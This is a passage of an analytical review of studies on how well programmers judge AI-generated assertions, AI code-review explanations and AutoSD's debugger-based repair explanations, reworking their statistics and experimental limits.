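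Developers often hold information of this kind. For example, a developer may know that older customer records have no postcode, while the assistant, which has never seen those records, writes code that assumes every record has one. The tests will pass unless she includes an old record, and a trace that works smoothly through the ordinary case gives her no reason to do so. We can't estimate how often this would happen in a real codebase from effects of about 4 points in a simplified hiring task. Developers may also hold on to what they know about their own systems more firmly than participants hold on to a rating they first see halfway through an experiment.

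The results on format carry over to code for mistakes that a reader can see on the page, such as the wrong calculations and false premises that Lim and colleagues planted. Their participants had everything they needed to check the reasoning, so the lack of a test does not explain why they missed errors in the plans. Plain steps should help a developer spot a false statement about what a library function does, but they may not help at all with a missing edge case, which was a far more common flaw in the coding traces that Xue and colleagues examined.

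Running the code does not make people better at judging which explanations help them. Exam takers felt that one-sided explanations helped most, and participants in Lim and colleagues' study liked plans best. Programmers show a similar weakness, since poor comments made them more confident when they judged generated assertions. A company that chooses how to display explanations by asking developers what they like could easily pick a display that hides mistakes.

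Palod and colleagues did not test the dual explanation on code, but it might be more useful to developers than it was to exam takers. For the faulty `highest_average` function, the case against could include the possibility that the loop stops before the last window. A developer could check this in a minute by running the function on a list whose largest values come at the end, whereas an exam taker could do little with such a suspicion. But dual explanations would also include suspected faults in correct code, and the developer would have to spend time checking those too.

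## Eighty-six programmers judging generated assertions

People in those experiments judged exam answers, logic problems and job candidates. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers on code. Participants saw short functions, each with a generated statement about its output, and decided whether the statement was right. About half of the statements were wrong. Most of the statements came with a comment describing them in English. These comments are post-hoc explanations, so the study is only indirect evidence about reasoning traces. It is more direct evidence about how often programmers miss plausible mistakes in generated code and whether text beside the code helps them find those mistakes.

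### A plausible assertion that fails

A postcondition assertion is an executable statement of what must be true of a function's output. In Python it starts with `assert`, and the program stops with an error if the condition is false. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) proposes using language models to turn a developer's request into such assertions, which are usually shorter than the code and check it every time it runs. He reports that generated postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. The approach depends on developers being able to tell good assertions from bad ones.

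One function in the experiment, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Participants saw one of these two assertions about it (I have renamed the variables):

```python
assert all(x in first and x in second for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))

assert result == sorted([x for x in first if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The top assertion is correct. It requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted with no repeats. The bottom assertion is meant to rebuild the answer from the first list and compare it with the result. Its last condition doesn't remove repeats, though it appears to, because it counts how often a value occurs in the result, where each value occurs only once.

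Kaufman and colleagues give an input on which the assertion wrongly fails. If the first list is `[1, 1, 2]` and the second is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]`, so it reports an error in a function that works.

Trying the assertion on the two examples in the function's documentation would not have exposed this, because neither example has a repeated value in the first list. One of them does have a repeated value in the second list, which could reassure a reader that the assertion covers repeats. Of the participants who saw this assertion, 90% accepted it.

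An assertion can also be correct and still miss bugs. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues distinguish correctness from completeness in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). An assertion is correct if it never fails on a right output, and its completeness is how many faulty versions of the function it catches. The condition `true` is always correct but catches nothing. Even the correct assertion for `common` is incomplete, since a function that always returned an empty list would pass it.

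### Twenty-six functions and five kinds of comment

The functions came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Endres and colleagues had already used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write assertions for them. Kaufman and colleagues kept functions with at least one correct and one incorrect assertion, and dropped assertions that were trivial or very long. The incorrect assertions had to contain logical errors, so that participants could not identify them just by spotting broken syntax. This left 26 functions with two assertions each.

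Each assertion appeared in five versions, one without a comment and four with different comments. The examples describe the correct assertion for `common`.

| Comment | How it relates to the assertion | Example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Says the same | Elements are in both lists, sorted, without repeats |
| Over-specified | Is stricter | Also says that each element occurs exactly once in both lists |
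| Under-specified | Is looser | Leaves out that there are no repeats |
| Incorrect | Adds something and omits something | Says only that the result contains all shared elements |
| None | | |

These labels describe how well the comment matches the assertion, whether or not the assertion fits the function. An exact comment can therefore accurately describe a wrong assertion. The "incorrect" comment in the table is true of the function, which does return all the shared elements, but it is labeled incorrect because the assertion doesn't check that.

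Each participant judged ten of the 260 combinations, which were spread evenly across the group. They were told to assume that the function itself was correct. For each item, they judged whether the assertion was correct, rated how completely it captured the function's behaviour, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. Two-thirds of the participants were professional developers, and the average age was 27. Everyone received a $12 gift card.

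The researchers had 719 judgments after removing answers given in under 20 seconds. Ten from each of the 86 programmers would have made 860, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Why the odds ratio is nearly three

Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their false acceptance rate was therefore 51%. Kaufman and colleagues summarize the gap as an odds ratio of 2.94, which follows from the percentages:

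- odds of judging a correct assertion rightly = 73.9 ÷ 26.1 = 2.83
- odds of judging an incorrect assertion rightly = 49.0 ÷ 51.0 = 0.96
- odds ratio = 2.83 ÷ 0.96 = 2.95, or 2.94 in the paper

People were right about correct assertions roughly one and a half times as often, not three times.

The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart but leaned towards accepting. They were therefore not simply guessing about the incorrect assertions, even though they judged only 49% of them correctly. In the standard model of such yes-or-no judgments, people with the same ability and no leaning would have been right about 62% of the time on both kinds, which is hardly different from the programmers' overall accuracy of 61.5% on an even mix. Telling developers to be more suspicious would thus mostly replace wrongly accepted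 assertions with wrongly rejected ones.

Participants' average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. A team that requested a second review only for assertions its reviewers felt unsure about would therefore not have found many more of the wrong ones.

The averages hide large differences between functions. Kaufman and colleagues report five functions separately, three where accuracy on the two assertions differed most and two where it differed least. Converted to acceptance rates, the results are:

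| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |

For the first three functions, participants hardly distinguished between the two assertions. They accepted both for `common` and rejected both for `match_parens`, so they did not always lean towards yes. The numbers are small (the 90% is probably nine people out of ten), and these functions are deliberately extreme cases.

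The paper's opening example shows how a small mistake in a generated assertion can mislead a reader. The function `has_close_elements` checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion generated for it skips all pairs with equal values, when it should only skip comparing an element with itself. For the list `[2.0, 2.0]` and a threshold of 0.5, the function correctly returns True, but the assertion fails.

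Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. People may be inclined to accept what an AI suggests, or finding a fault may be harder than confirming there is none. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no participants saw the same assertions labelled as a colleague's work.

An older study supports the second explanation. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues had 30 students at two South Korean universities judge conditions that a tool called Daikon had inferred from runs of Java programs. No language model was involved, and the students worked on paper. Depending on the program, they misjudged an average of 9% to 32% of the correct conditions and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones. They knew that a tool had produced the conditions, so trust in machines may have contributed, but the gap can occur without fluent AI-written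 text.

### How many wrong assertions survive review

Suppose 20 out of 100 generated assertions are wrong, and one developer accepts or rejects each assertion at the rates in the experiment.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct assertions | 59 | 21 |
| 20 wrong assertions | 10 | 10 |

Of the 69 assertions the developer accepted, 10 are wrong. That is about 15%, compared with 20% before the review. She also rejected 21 correct assertions, about twice as many as the wrong ones she caught. Whatever the initial share of wrong assertions, the review multiplies the odds that an assertion is wrong by 0.51 ÷ 0.739, or 0.69.

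The starting figure of 20 is a reasonable assumption. In Endres and colleagues' data, 23% to 37% of GPT-4's assertions were wrong, depending on the prompt. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) tested newer models on functions from real projects, where each answer was a set of several postconditions. GPT-5 produced a correct set on the first try 48% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 63% of the time, or 81% when the prompt included a short guide to the specification language.

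A person would not have to catch all of those failures. In a sample of 50, Zhang and Zhai attributed 54% to misuse of the specification language, which often causes an error when someone compiles or runs the code. In another 34%, the assertions required behaviour that neither the code nor its documentation supported. If that 34% share holds for both models when they work without the guide, and software filters out every other failure, about 17% of Claude's remaining sets and 27% of GPT-5's would be wrong.

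The calculation also assumes that developers accept wrong assertions at the same rate whether a fifth or half of the assertions are wrong. They might be less watchful when fewer are wrong. The Daikon study gives some support for the assumption, because its students missed incorrect conditions at broadly similar rates even though only 17% to 35% of their conditions were incorrect.

If two developers judged each assertion independently and both had to approve it, they would accept about five of the 20 wrong assertions and 44 of the 80 correct ones. But a second reviewer would help less than this suggests, because people tend to miss the same mistakes. For the wrong assertion about `common`, a second reader would probably have agreed with the first.

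The 59 correct assertions also offer only partial protection. Zhang and Zhai planted small bugs in each function and checked whether the generated postconditions caught all of them. About half of GPT-5's correct sets and a third of Claude's caught every bug.

Participants in the Kaufman experiment tended to give higher completeness ratings to assertions that could catch more of the planted bugs, but the rank correlation was only 0.18. Kaufman and colleagues describe this as an intuitive understanding of completeness, which seems generous for so weak a correlation.

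### Poor comments and confidence

Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but they found no significant difference in accuracy between assertions with and without a comment, even when the comment was exact. People took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none (114.5 seconds against 94.3), so they seem to have read it. A modest benefit is still possible, because each kind of comment accounts for only about 144 judgments, and a difference of 11 percentage points between two of them could be due to chance.

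The abstract says that low-quality explanations could reduce accuracy while increasing confidence. This combines two results with different baselines.

Participants judged assertions less accurately with under-specified comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). They judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with under-specified comments, which corresponds to odds of 1.19. Dividing by 0.58 gives odds of 2.05 for exact comments, or an accuracy of roughly 67%. This figure is approximate because the statistical model also accounts for differences between people and between items.

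Programmers were more confident on average with under-specified comments (4.25 out of 5) than with no comment (3.99, p = 0.005). Accuracy was 62.7% without a comment, about 8 points higher than with an under-specified one, but Kaufman and colleagues call that difference anecdotal. The evidence that vague comments raise confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lower accuracy compared with no comment.

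Even the accuracy result is fragile, because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. A simple correction for comparing exact comments with three kinds of poor ones would raise the p-value from 0.037 to about 0.11. The confidence result would remain significant after a similar correction. But the paper doesn't report a confidence figure for exact comments, so it's unclear whether vague comments in particular made people more confident or any comment would have.

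Only the under-specified comments had these effects, although the abstract refers to low-quality explanations in general. Comments that contradicted the assertion did not significantly reduce accuracy, possibly because a false claim is easier to notice than an omission, like those in the coding traces that Xue and colleagues collected. The under-specified comment for `common`, for example, is true but incomplete, and it reads like a good description.

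Human-written comments also showed no clear benefit in an experiment summarized in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Commenting source code* (2021). In it, 277 programmers fixed and extended existing code, and the comments had no significant effect on whether they did so correctly.

Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Viverra*, had more success with comments that a program had checked first. Their system writes C code with assertions about it, tries to prove the assertions, and shows only the proven ones, translated into English. Crowdworkers answered questions about the code more accurately and faster with these comments than without them. The proofs cover a simplified version of the program, with limits such as how often a loop runs. The study did not measure false acceptance, since the workers did not have to detect false comments. Its results suggest that comments can help people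 understand code when they don't also have to judge whether the comments are true.

### How ten developers reached their verdicts

To find out how people make these judgments, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for the five functions in the table above. Seven were professionals, and nine had more than five years of experience. All the assertions had exact comments. The researchers identified five strategies, which people often combined:

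- Clause comparison: matching each part of the assertion with a requirement in the documentation or the code.
- Logic walk-through: following the data through the assertion step by step.
- Positive examples: working through an input and output that the assertion accepts.
- Negative examples: working through an input and output that the assertion rejects.
- Intuition: deciding that it seems right or wrong without a systematic check.

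Judgments that involved intuition were wrong most often. They made up 12 of the 50 judgments but seven of the 11 wrong ones.

Clause comparison worked well when the mistake was a missing requirement. The incorrect assertion for `any_int` left out the condition that all the numbers must be integers, and several people noticed. Clause comparison is less useful for `common`, where the faulty assertion has a part that seems to match each word of the documentation. Readers expect a check for uniqueness where the condition with `count` appears, and they have to work out what the condition does to see that it doesn't check uniqueness.

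An example with a repeated value would have exposed that mistake, but people rarely started with examples of this kind. They used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they already suspected the error and wanted to confirm it. In the main experiment, participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. They may have found the mistake because they took longer, or they may have spent the extra time confirming a suspicion they already had, in which case asking developers to take longer would not help much.

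The ten developers did much better than the survey participants. The paper's totals imply that they caught 24 of the 30 incorrect assertions they saw (80%) and wrongly rejected five of the 20 correct ones. Survey participants caught about half of the incorrect assertions for the same five functions. Having to explain a judgment aloud may make people check more carefully, but the group was small and fairly experienced, and always had an exact comment, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

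Experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions and use of language models made no detectable difference in the main experiment. The Daikon study also found no link with experience or grades among its students. These results are weak evidence that experience doesn't matter. Most of the 86 programmers had between one and ten years of experience, and each made about eight judgments, so chance alone would typically move a person's score by 17 percentage points.

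The form of the assertion mattered more. The odds of judging an assertion correctly were about twice as high if it checked the type of a value or required a number to equal some expression. These analyses were exploratory, so the figures need confirmation. Endres and colleagues found that equality checks caught 82% of the bugs that models naturally make, while type checks caught only 14%. If developers do judge equality checks well, a tool that generated more of them would produce assertions that are easier to review and catch more bugs.

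### Running the assertion instead of reading it

Participants answered an online survey, and the paper doesn't mention any way for them to run the code. Running it would have settled many of their doubts, because they could assume the function was correct, so any failure would mean the assertion was wrong. A program could test each assertion by running `common` on a few hundred random lists and reporting any failures. Lists with repeated numbers would soon have revealed the faulty assertion.

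In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to write conditions for 40 programming tasks and checked the conditions with handwritten tests. Adding automatically generated tests showed that some conditions that had passed were wrong.

At work, though, the same assistant has often written both the function and the assertion, and the function may be wrong too. A failed assertion then shows only that the two are inconsistent, and someone still has to decide whether `common` should return `[1]` or `[1, 1]`. The developer who asked for the function is in a better position to decide than the participants were, because she knows what she wanted. But HumanEval functions are short, self-contained and much simpler than most real code, and Kaufman and colleagues expect larger programs to make the problem worse.

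The comments came from older GPT models, mainly GPT-3.5. Newer models would presumably write fewer vague or incorrect comments, but this might not help much, since even the exact comments brought no clear improvement. Each comment restated its assertion in English, so readers could learn what the line required but got no reason to doubt it. A reasoning trace might help more, for instance if it covered the case of repeated values, but the experiment didn't test this.

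Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, warn that people who have to approve generated code will often do so without thinking. Their tool instead asks users about concrete examples, which are easier to judge. For `common`, a developer could say which of the two results she wants for the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, without reading either assertion. The tool has to choose its examples well, because people tire of even simple questions when there are too many.

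## Thirty-four participants reviewing code changes with AI explanations

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people nine real pull requests, which are proposed changes that the maintainers of a shared program can accept or reject. An AI had reviewed each change and recommended a decision, and participants saw varying amounts of its review before deciding for themselves. The AI's recommendations were all correct in the sense that they matched the maintainers' actual decisions.

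### One pull request in three displays

The nine code changes came from a Python repository run by The Algorithms, a volunteer project that collects textbook algorithms. Each modified fewer than 55 lines and was understandable without knowing the rest of the repository. The project had accepted four of them and rejected five.

One of the easy ones, which the project accepted, changed a file that computes the average of a list. The version of that file on the project's website contains a function that works like this (simplified, with a renamed variable and a different example):

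```python
def mean(values):
    """
    >>> mean([2, 4])
    3.0
    """
    if not values:
        raise ValueError("No numbers given")
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Participants saw the lines the pull request added and removed, not the finished file, which may have changed since. The code was on the left of the screen, with the AI's recommendation below it. Any other information depended on the display. The wording in this table is invented but follows the structure Gao and colleagues describe.

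| Display | What the AI's review might look like |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Accept |
| With comments | Also a list beside the code, with items such as "Error handling: The function now raises a clear error for an empty list." |
| With comments and explanations | Also a highlight on `if not values:`, which opens a note: "Evidence: the new check for an empty list. Reasoning: without it, the division would fail. Impact: supports accepting." |

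Each list of comments had between 5 and 10 items and averaged 320 words. The items included comments on documentation, naming, formatting, efficiency, edge cases and correctness. The explanations attached to the code averaged another 473 words. Participants had to move the pointer over the highlighted code to read an explanation, and the paper does not report how often they did.

Every participant reviewed three pull requests in each display, one easy, one medium and one hard. For each one, they accepted or rejected the change and typed a short reason. After each set of three, they rated the AI on seven statements, such as "I can count on it to be correct all the time."

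OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the text. It isn't a reasoning model, so it has no reasoning trace to show. It wrote the comments before its recommendation. The researchers chose this order because a model that decides first may write comments merely to justify its decision. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in a second step, after the recommendation, so they are post-hoc even though each one describes how its point affected the recommendation.

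### Trust, agreement and time

| Display | Stated trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI | Mean time per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.67% (68 of 102) | 164 s | 132 s |
| With comments | 3.77 | 89.22% (91 of 102) | 148 s | 124 s |
| With comments and explanations | 3.99 | 77.45% (79 of 102) | 166 s | 130 s |

Three displays make three pairs to compare, and each extra comparison raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. Gao and colleagues adjusted for this with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons.

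| Comparison | Trust, corrected p | Agreement, corrected p |
|---|---|---|
| Comments against recommendation only | 0.14 | 0.0002 |
| Explanations against recommendation only | 0.0002 | 0.23 |
| Explanations against comments | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Only two of the six differences survive. People trusted the AI more with the full explanations than with a bare recommendation, and they agreed with it more often with comments than without them.

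The drop in agreement from comments to explanations is not statistically significant after correction. The drop was 12 judgments out of 102, or about one extra disagreement for every three participants. The corrected 95% confidence interval, calculated from the paper's test statistic, runs from practically no difference to a drop of 24 percentage points.

Stated trust was therefore highest in one display and agreement in another, but both results are uncertain because they depend on the comparison between comments and explanations. The effect of comments on decisions is much clearer. They raised agreement by 23 points, while trust rose by only about a third of a point on the five-point scale, which was not statistically significant after the correction. A company that only asked its developers how much they trusted an AI reviewer could miss most of how its comments affected their decisions.

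The trust score also combines statements whose ratings varied by different amounts between displays. Ratings of the AI's reliability and of how well it worked differed clearly. The statement closest to actual reliance was about feeling safe that relying on the system would give the right answers, and its ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.077).

Time per task did not differ significantly either (p = 0.57). On average, people took 19 seconds longer with explanations than with comments alone, but one review that lasted more than 19 minutes accounts for about 10 of those seconds. The medians differ by only six seconds.

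In at least half of the reviews in that display, participants probably skimmed or skipped part of what the AI had written. Even the shortest set of comments and the shortest set of explanations would together take 2 minutes and 40 seconds to read at about 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for English prose. Half of the reviews were over within 2 minutes and 10 seconds, including the time to study the code and type a reason.

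Reading the comments would take about 80 seconds, but people who had them were no slower than people who saw only the recommendation. They either skimmed the comments or spent less time on the code. Spending less time on the code would matter more for catching bugs, but it's impossible to tell from the recorded times which happened.

### An AI that was always right

The researchers checked the AI's recommendations by hand and kept their quality constant so that any difference between displays would not come from better or worse advice. This seriously limits the study, because the AI always matched the project's decision, which makes agreement with the AI and accuracy the same number. Participants with comments followed the AI, and so made the right decision, in 89% of their reviews.

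Someone who copied every recommendation without looking at the code would have scored 100%. The comments may have helped people see what was good or bad about a change, or they may only have made the recommendation sound reasonable. Either effect could explain the rise to 89%. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, the two effects would have produced very different results.

A false acceptance in this experiment meant approving a change that the project had rejected. Participants could do this only by going against the AI, so every false acceptance was a case of relying on the AI too little. Overreliance could not occur, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations make people accept bad advice, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

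Participants who saw an AI recommendation without an explanation matched the project's decision two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing. Because no one reviewed the code without a recommendation, it is unknown how much of the participants' result came from their own reading of the code.

The project's decision is also an imperfect standard. Maintainers may reject a sound change because it duplicates other work or breaks a style rule, and they sometimes accept code with faults. When participants overruled the AI, they most often cited correctness and pointed to specific faults. Some of them may have judged the code correctly but been counted as wrong because the maintainers decided differently.

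### Nine pull requests, a faulty shuffle and a mixed group

With only nine pull requests, it matters which ones appeared in which display. The program that ran the study was meant to assign them at random, but it sorted the sets of tasks using a comparison that returned random results, which does not make every order equally likely. For example, an insertion sort of three items with random comparisons leaves the last item in place half the time, while a fair shuffle would leave it there a third of the time.

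Some pull requests therefore appeared more often in some displays than in others, which could have skewed the comparison between displays. As an invented example, suppose people agreed with the AI on 90% of one set of tasks, 78% of a second and 65% of a third, whatever the display. If one display drew half its tasks from the first set and a quarter from each of the others, while another drew half from the third set and a quarter from each of the others, agreement would differ by about 6 points for this reason alone. That is half the drop from comments to explanations and about a quarter of the rise that came with comments. The study's published data record which tasks each display used, so other researchers could compare the displays on each pull request separately.

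The researchers recruited the participants in May 2025 through Prolific, an online service that finds people for paid studies, and offered $7 an hour. Sixteen held developer jobs, eight were students and nine chose "Other", which leaves one of the 34 unaccounted for. All had passed a screening question about Python, but they rated their own skill in it at 3.18 out of 5 on average, and at least one person chose the lowest rating.

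Some participants hardly reviewed the code. After several people rushed through a pilot, the researchers made the written reason compulsory. Even so, the fastest participant in the main study finished all nine reviews and the three questionnaires in just over four minutes. The researchers kept everyone in the analysis, and the paper doesn't mention a bonus for correct decisions. A maintainer who will have to work with the code later has more reason to check it and probably knows the project's standards, which these participants had to guess.

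### The scrutiny hypothesis

Gao and colleagues suggest that a detailed explanation makes an AI reviewer more credible but also gives people more to dispute. If so, trust would rise with each added layer of detail, while agreement would be highest at a moderate amount. They rightly offer this as a hypothesis for future tests, since neither difference between the comments and the full explanations was statistically significant after the correction.

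The best evidence for it is the reasons participants typed. Every response that doubted or disagreed with the AI's reasoning came from the display with explanations. One participant accepted a change that the AI recommended rejecting, explaining that the AI's argument seemed plausible "but the final decision contradicts it".

Checking whether an argument supports its conclusion is sensible and does not require running the code. The explanations may have made this mismatch easier to notice because each one described how its point affected the recommendation, although the display without explanations also showed the comments and the recommendation together. But by the study's measure, the participant made a mistake, because the project had also rejected this change. The AI's recommendation was right, but its argument was poor. The example shows that an explanation can prompt a reader to challenge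 the AI and make a worse decision as a result.

Such responses were rare. In the display with explanations, participants mentioned the AI in only 11 of their reasons, including those that agreed with it. They disagreed with the AI 23 times in that display, so in at least 12 of those cases they didn't criticize its reasoning. They disagreed most often, 34 times, when they saw only the recommendation and had no reasoning to dispute. People may ignore advice that comes without reasons, which would fit the hypothesis, but it also means that disagreement alone doesn't show that someone read closely.

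The reasons participants typed are an imperfect record of what influenced them. Only 3.42% of the reasons mentioned the AI, but participants may have repeated its arguments as their own. One participant praised a change for "clearer naming, type hints, and integrated doctest examples" (doctests are runnable examples in a function's documentation, such as the lines starting with `>>>` in the function above). The AI's comments also covered naming, type annotations and testing. If participants did repeat its arguments, the AI influenced them more than the 3.42% suggests.

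The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of detail, because the explanations differed from the comments in more than length. They were also attached to particular lines of code, which were highlighted. Gao and colleagues mention that participants may have focused on the highlighted code and paid less attention to the comments. Agreement would then fall because participants missed some of the AI's arguments, rather than because they scrutinized them. A record of which explanations each participant opened would help distinguish these causes, since scrutiny should produce more disagreement among those who opened more explanations.

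*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of AI-written pull requests, who considered plausible explanations and even passing tests insufficient on their own. This fits the idea that developers scrutinize what an AI tells them, but it describes what they think they should require. In the experiment, about 320 words of comments were enough to raise agreement by 23 points. The survey also concerned code that an AI had written, whereas the participants on Prolific used an AI's opinion of code that others had submitted.

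### What planted errors would add

Gao and colleagues propose a larger experiment with the same three displays and a mix of right and flawed recommendations. It would show whether people who read explanations dispute the AI mainly when it is wrong. The numbers below illustrate two possible results. The rates for right advice are rounded from the original experiment, and the rates for flawed advice are invented.

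| Display and possible result | Followed right advice | Followed flawed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 89% | 75% |
| Explanations, if they help people find errors | 77% | 45% |
| Explanations, if they only make people disagree more | 77% | 63% |

In the second row, people disagree with the AI more often whether it is right or wrong, but the increase is much larger when it is wrong. In the third, the increase is 12 points in both cases, so the explanations have not helped people tell good advice from bad. The published experiment measured disagreement only when the AI was right, and there the two rows look the same.

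Even in the better result, explanations would prevent 30 errors for every 100 pieces of flawed advice but cause 12 for every 100 pieces of correct advice. They would increase the number of correct decisions only if the AI were wrong more than about 29% of the time. A team might still prefer them with a more accurate AI, because releasing a bug is usually worse than taking a second look at sound code.

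Researchers should use mistakes the model actually made, as in a trial of reasoning traces. If they instead changed "accept" to "reject", every flawed review would contain the kind of contradiction that one participant noticed. They would do better to use pull requests where the AI's recommendation differed from the project's decision and an expert confirmed that the project was right.

The location of the fault matters too. Suppose a change to the `mean` function divided by `len(values) - 1`, and the AI recommended accepting it because of the new check for an empty list. The highlight would be on the check, two lines above the bug. This highlight might lead a reviewer to examine the whole function more closely, or make her think only the check was worth examining. To find out, researchers would have to place some faults in highlighted code and others outside it.

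An experiment would need about 40 judgments of flawed advice per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 45%, assuming independent judgments and the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 75% to 63% would take about 230 per display. If one of the three recommendations that each of the 34 participants saw in a display had been flawed, the study would have collected 34 judgments of flawed advice per display.

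## Explanations and AI help in debugging

A developer who is debugging knows that the program has failed, unlike a reviewer, who reads a proposed change without knowing whether anything is wrong with it. The developer can usually run the program again to see what it does. An AI that proposes a repair can also run the program, so its explanation can include facts about how the program behaves as well as arguments.

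### A model that uses a debugger

AutoSD (Automated Scientific Debugging) was an early tool of this kind. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*. They based it on Andreas Zeller's advice that programmers write down each guess about a bug and test it. AutoSD tests its guesses with a debugger, which can pause a program at a chosen line and show the values of its variables.

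The language model first receives the faulty function, a test that fails, the error message and the bug report if one exists. It then works in rounds:

1. The model states a hypothesis about the cause of the bug.
2. It predicts what an experiment will show if the hypothesis is right.
3. It writes the experiment, which is either a debugger command or a trial change to the code followed by the failing test.
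4. AutoSD runs the experiment and adds the actual result to the record.
5. The model reads the result and concludes that the hypothesis is supported, rejected or undecided.

Debugging stops after three rounds, or sooner if the model marks it as finished. The model then writes a patch, and the developer can read the record as an explanation of the patch.

For the faulty `highest_average` function, an invented record might list 6.5 as the test's expected result for the values 1, 2, 3, 10 with `k` equal to 2.

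| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The loop stops before the last window. | Adding 1 to the limit will fix the function. |
| Prediction | `start` will never reach 2. | The failing test will pass. |
| Experiment | Pause where the code computes `average` and print `start`. | Change the limit to `len(values) - k + 1` and run the test. |
| Observation | 0, 1 | No error |
| Conclusion | Supported | Supported, debugging finished |

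The observations come from the debugger and the test, while the model writes everything else. The patch can be wrong even when every observation is true. Suppose the model had changed the limit to `len(values) - 1`. When `k` is 2, this gives the same limit, so the test would pass and the record would look just as convincing. But when `k` is 1, the loop would skip the last value.

The model writes the record before the patch, so the record is closer to a reasoning trace than to a post-hoc explanation, although AutoSD's ChatGPT model was not a reasoning model. The record may also include hypotheses that did not directly influence the patch, because AutoSD deletes rejected hypotheses from the model's input before asking for the patch. Developers can still see these hypotheses.

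### Twenty people reviewing twelve patches

Kang and colleagues asked 14 students and six professional developers to review patches that AutoSD had written for 12 Python bugs. Six bugs came from real projects. The researchers created the other six by making a small change to a short function so that exactly one test failed. All 12 patches passed the test that had originally failed, but four were wrong.

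Each participant reviewed six patches, two of them wrong, and saw AutoSD's explanation for three of the six. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether each patch was correct. Each explanation appeared as a list of hypotheses, coloured green if supported, red if rejected and yellow if undecided. Participants could click on a hypothesis to read the full record. The web page showed the code, the failing test and the patch, so anyone who wanted to repeat an experiment would probably have had to copy the code elsewhere.

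| Accuracy with the explanation | Real bugs | Artificial bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 2 |
| Lower | 1 | 1 |
| No different | 0 | 3 |

The time people took did not differ significantly for any patch. In the journal version, published under the same title, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the effect on accuracy was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The counts in the table are weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time if explanations made no difference. Only about five people judged each patch with its explanation, so one person's answer could change the accuracy for that patch by 20 percentage points.

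Explanations improved accuracy on both of the wrong patches for real bugs, so participants did not accept a patch just because it came with an explanation. One of these explanations was poor. The program never reached the line where the model tried to pause it, and the model then suggested that the test was wrong. Only 16% of those who saw this explanation (probably one person in six) found it helpful, yet the group as a whole judged the patch more accurately than those who had no explanation. The colours alone could have had this effect, because a list with no green entries shows that the AI confirmed none of its guesses. The unclear traces in the false-trust study gave readers a similar warning.

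Explanations lowered accuracy for two patches. One correctly fixed a real bug, but the explanation made people more cautious, and they said they needed more information. This lowered their score because "unsure" never counted as a right answer. The other patch was for an artificial bug, and the people who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. The explanation misled them even though it included real debugger results.

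### Why the professionals were more reserved

More than half of the students were satisfied with AutoSD, and ten of the 14 said they missed the explanations when they didn't have them. Some worked through the patch first, then compared their thoughts with the explanation, while others used the explanation to decide where to look.

Only one of the six professionals was satisfied, though three agreed that explanations matter in a repair tool. They wanted AutoSD's explanations to refer to the specification or the "business logic", meaning what the program is supposed to do for its users. Otherwise, they said, they would have to verify the explanations rigorously and still gain little. They also found the text too wordy and wanted the tool inside their code editor.

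In one of the better-liked explanations, AutoSD found that a header, a piece of information sent along with a web message, contained the word "Chunked" with a capital letter. Its patch converted the text to lower case. A debugger can show that the capital letter is there, but not whether the program should accept it, which is what the explanations were missing. In this case the failing test showed the intended behavior, but a developer at work may have to check a specification or ask a colleague.

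The debugger results also seem to have impressed the professionals less than the students. Of all participants, 80% said that real execution results increased their trust in the explanation. More than 90% of the students said so, which means that only two or three of the six professionals did. All six worked for a company that specializes in software testing, so they may have been harder to satisfy than most developers.

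### Repairs checked by a prover

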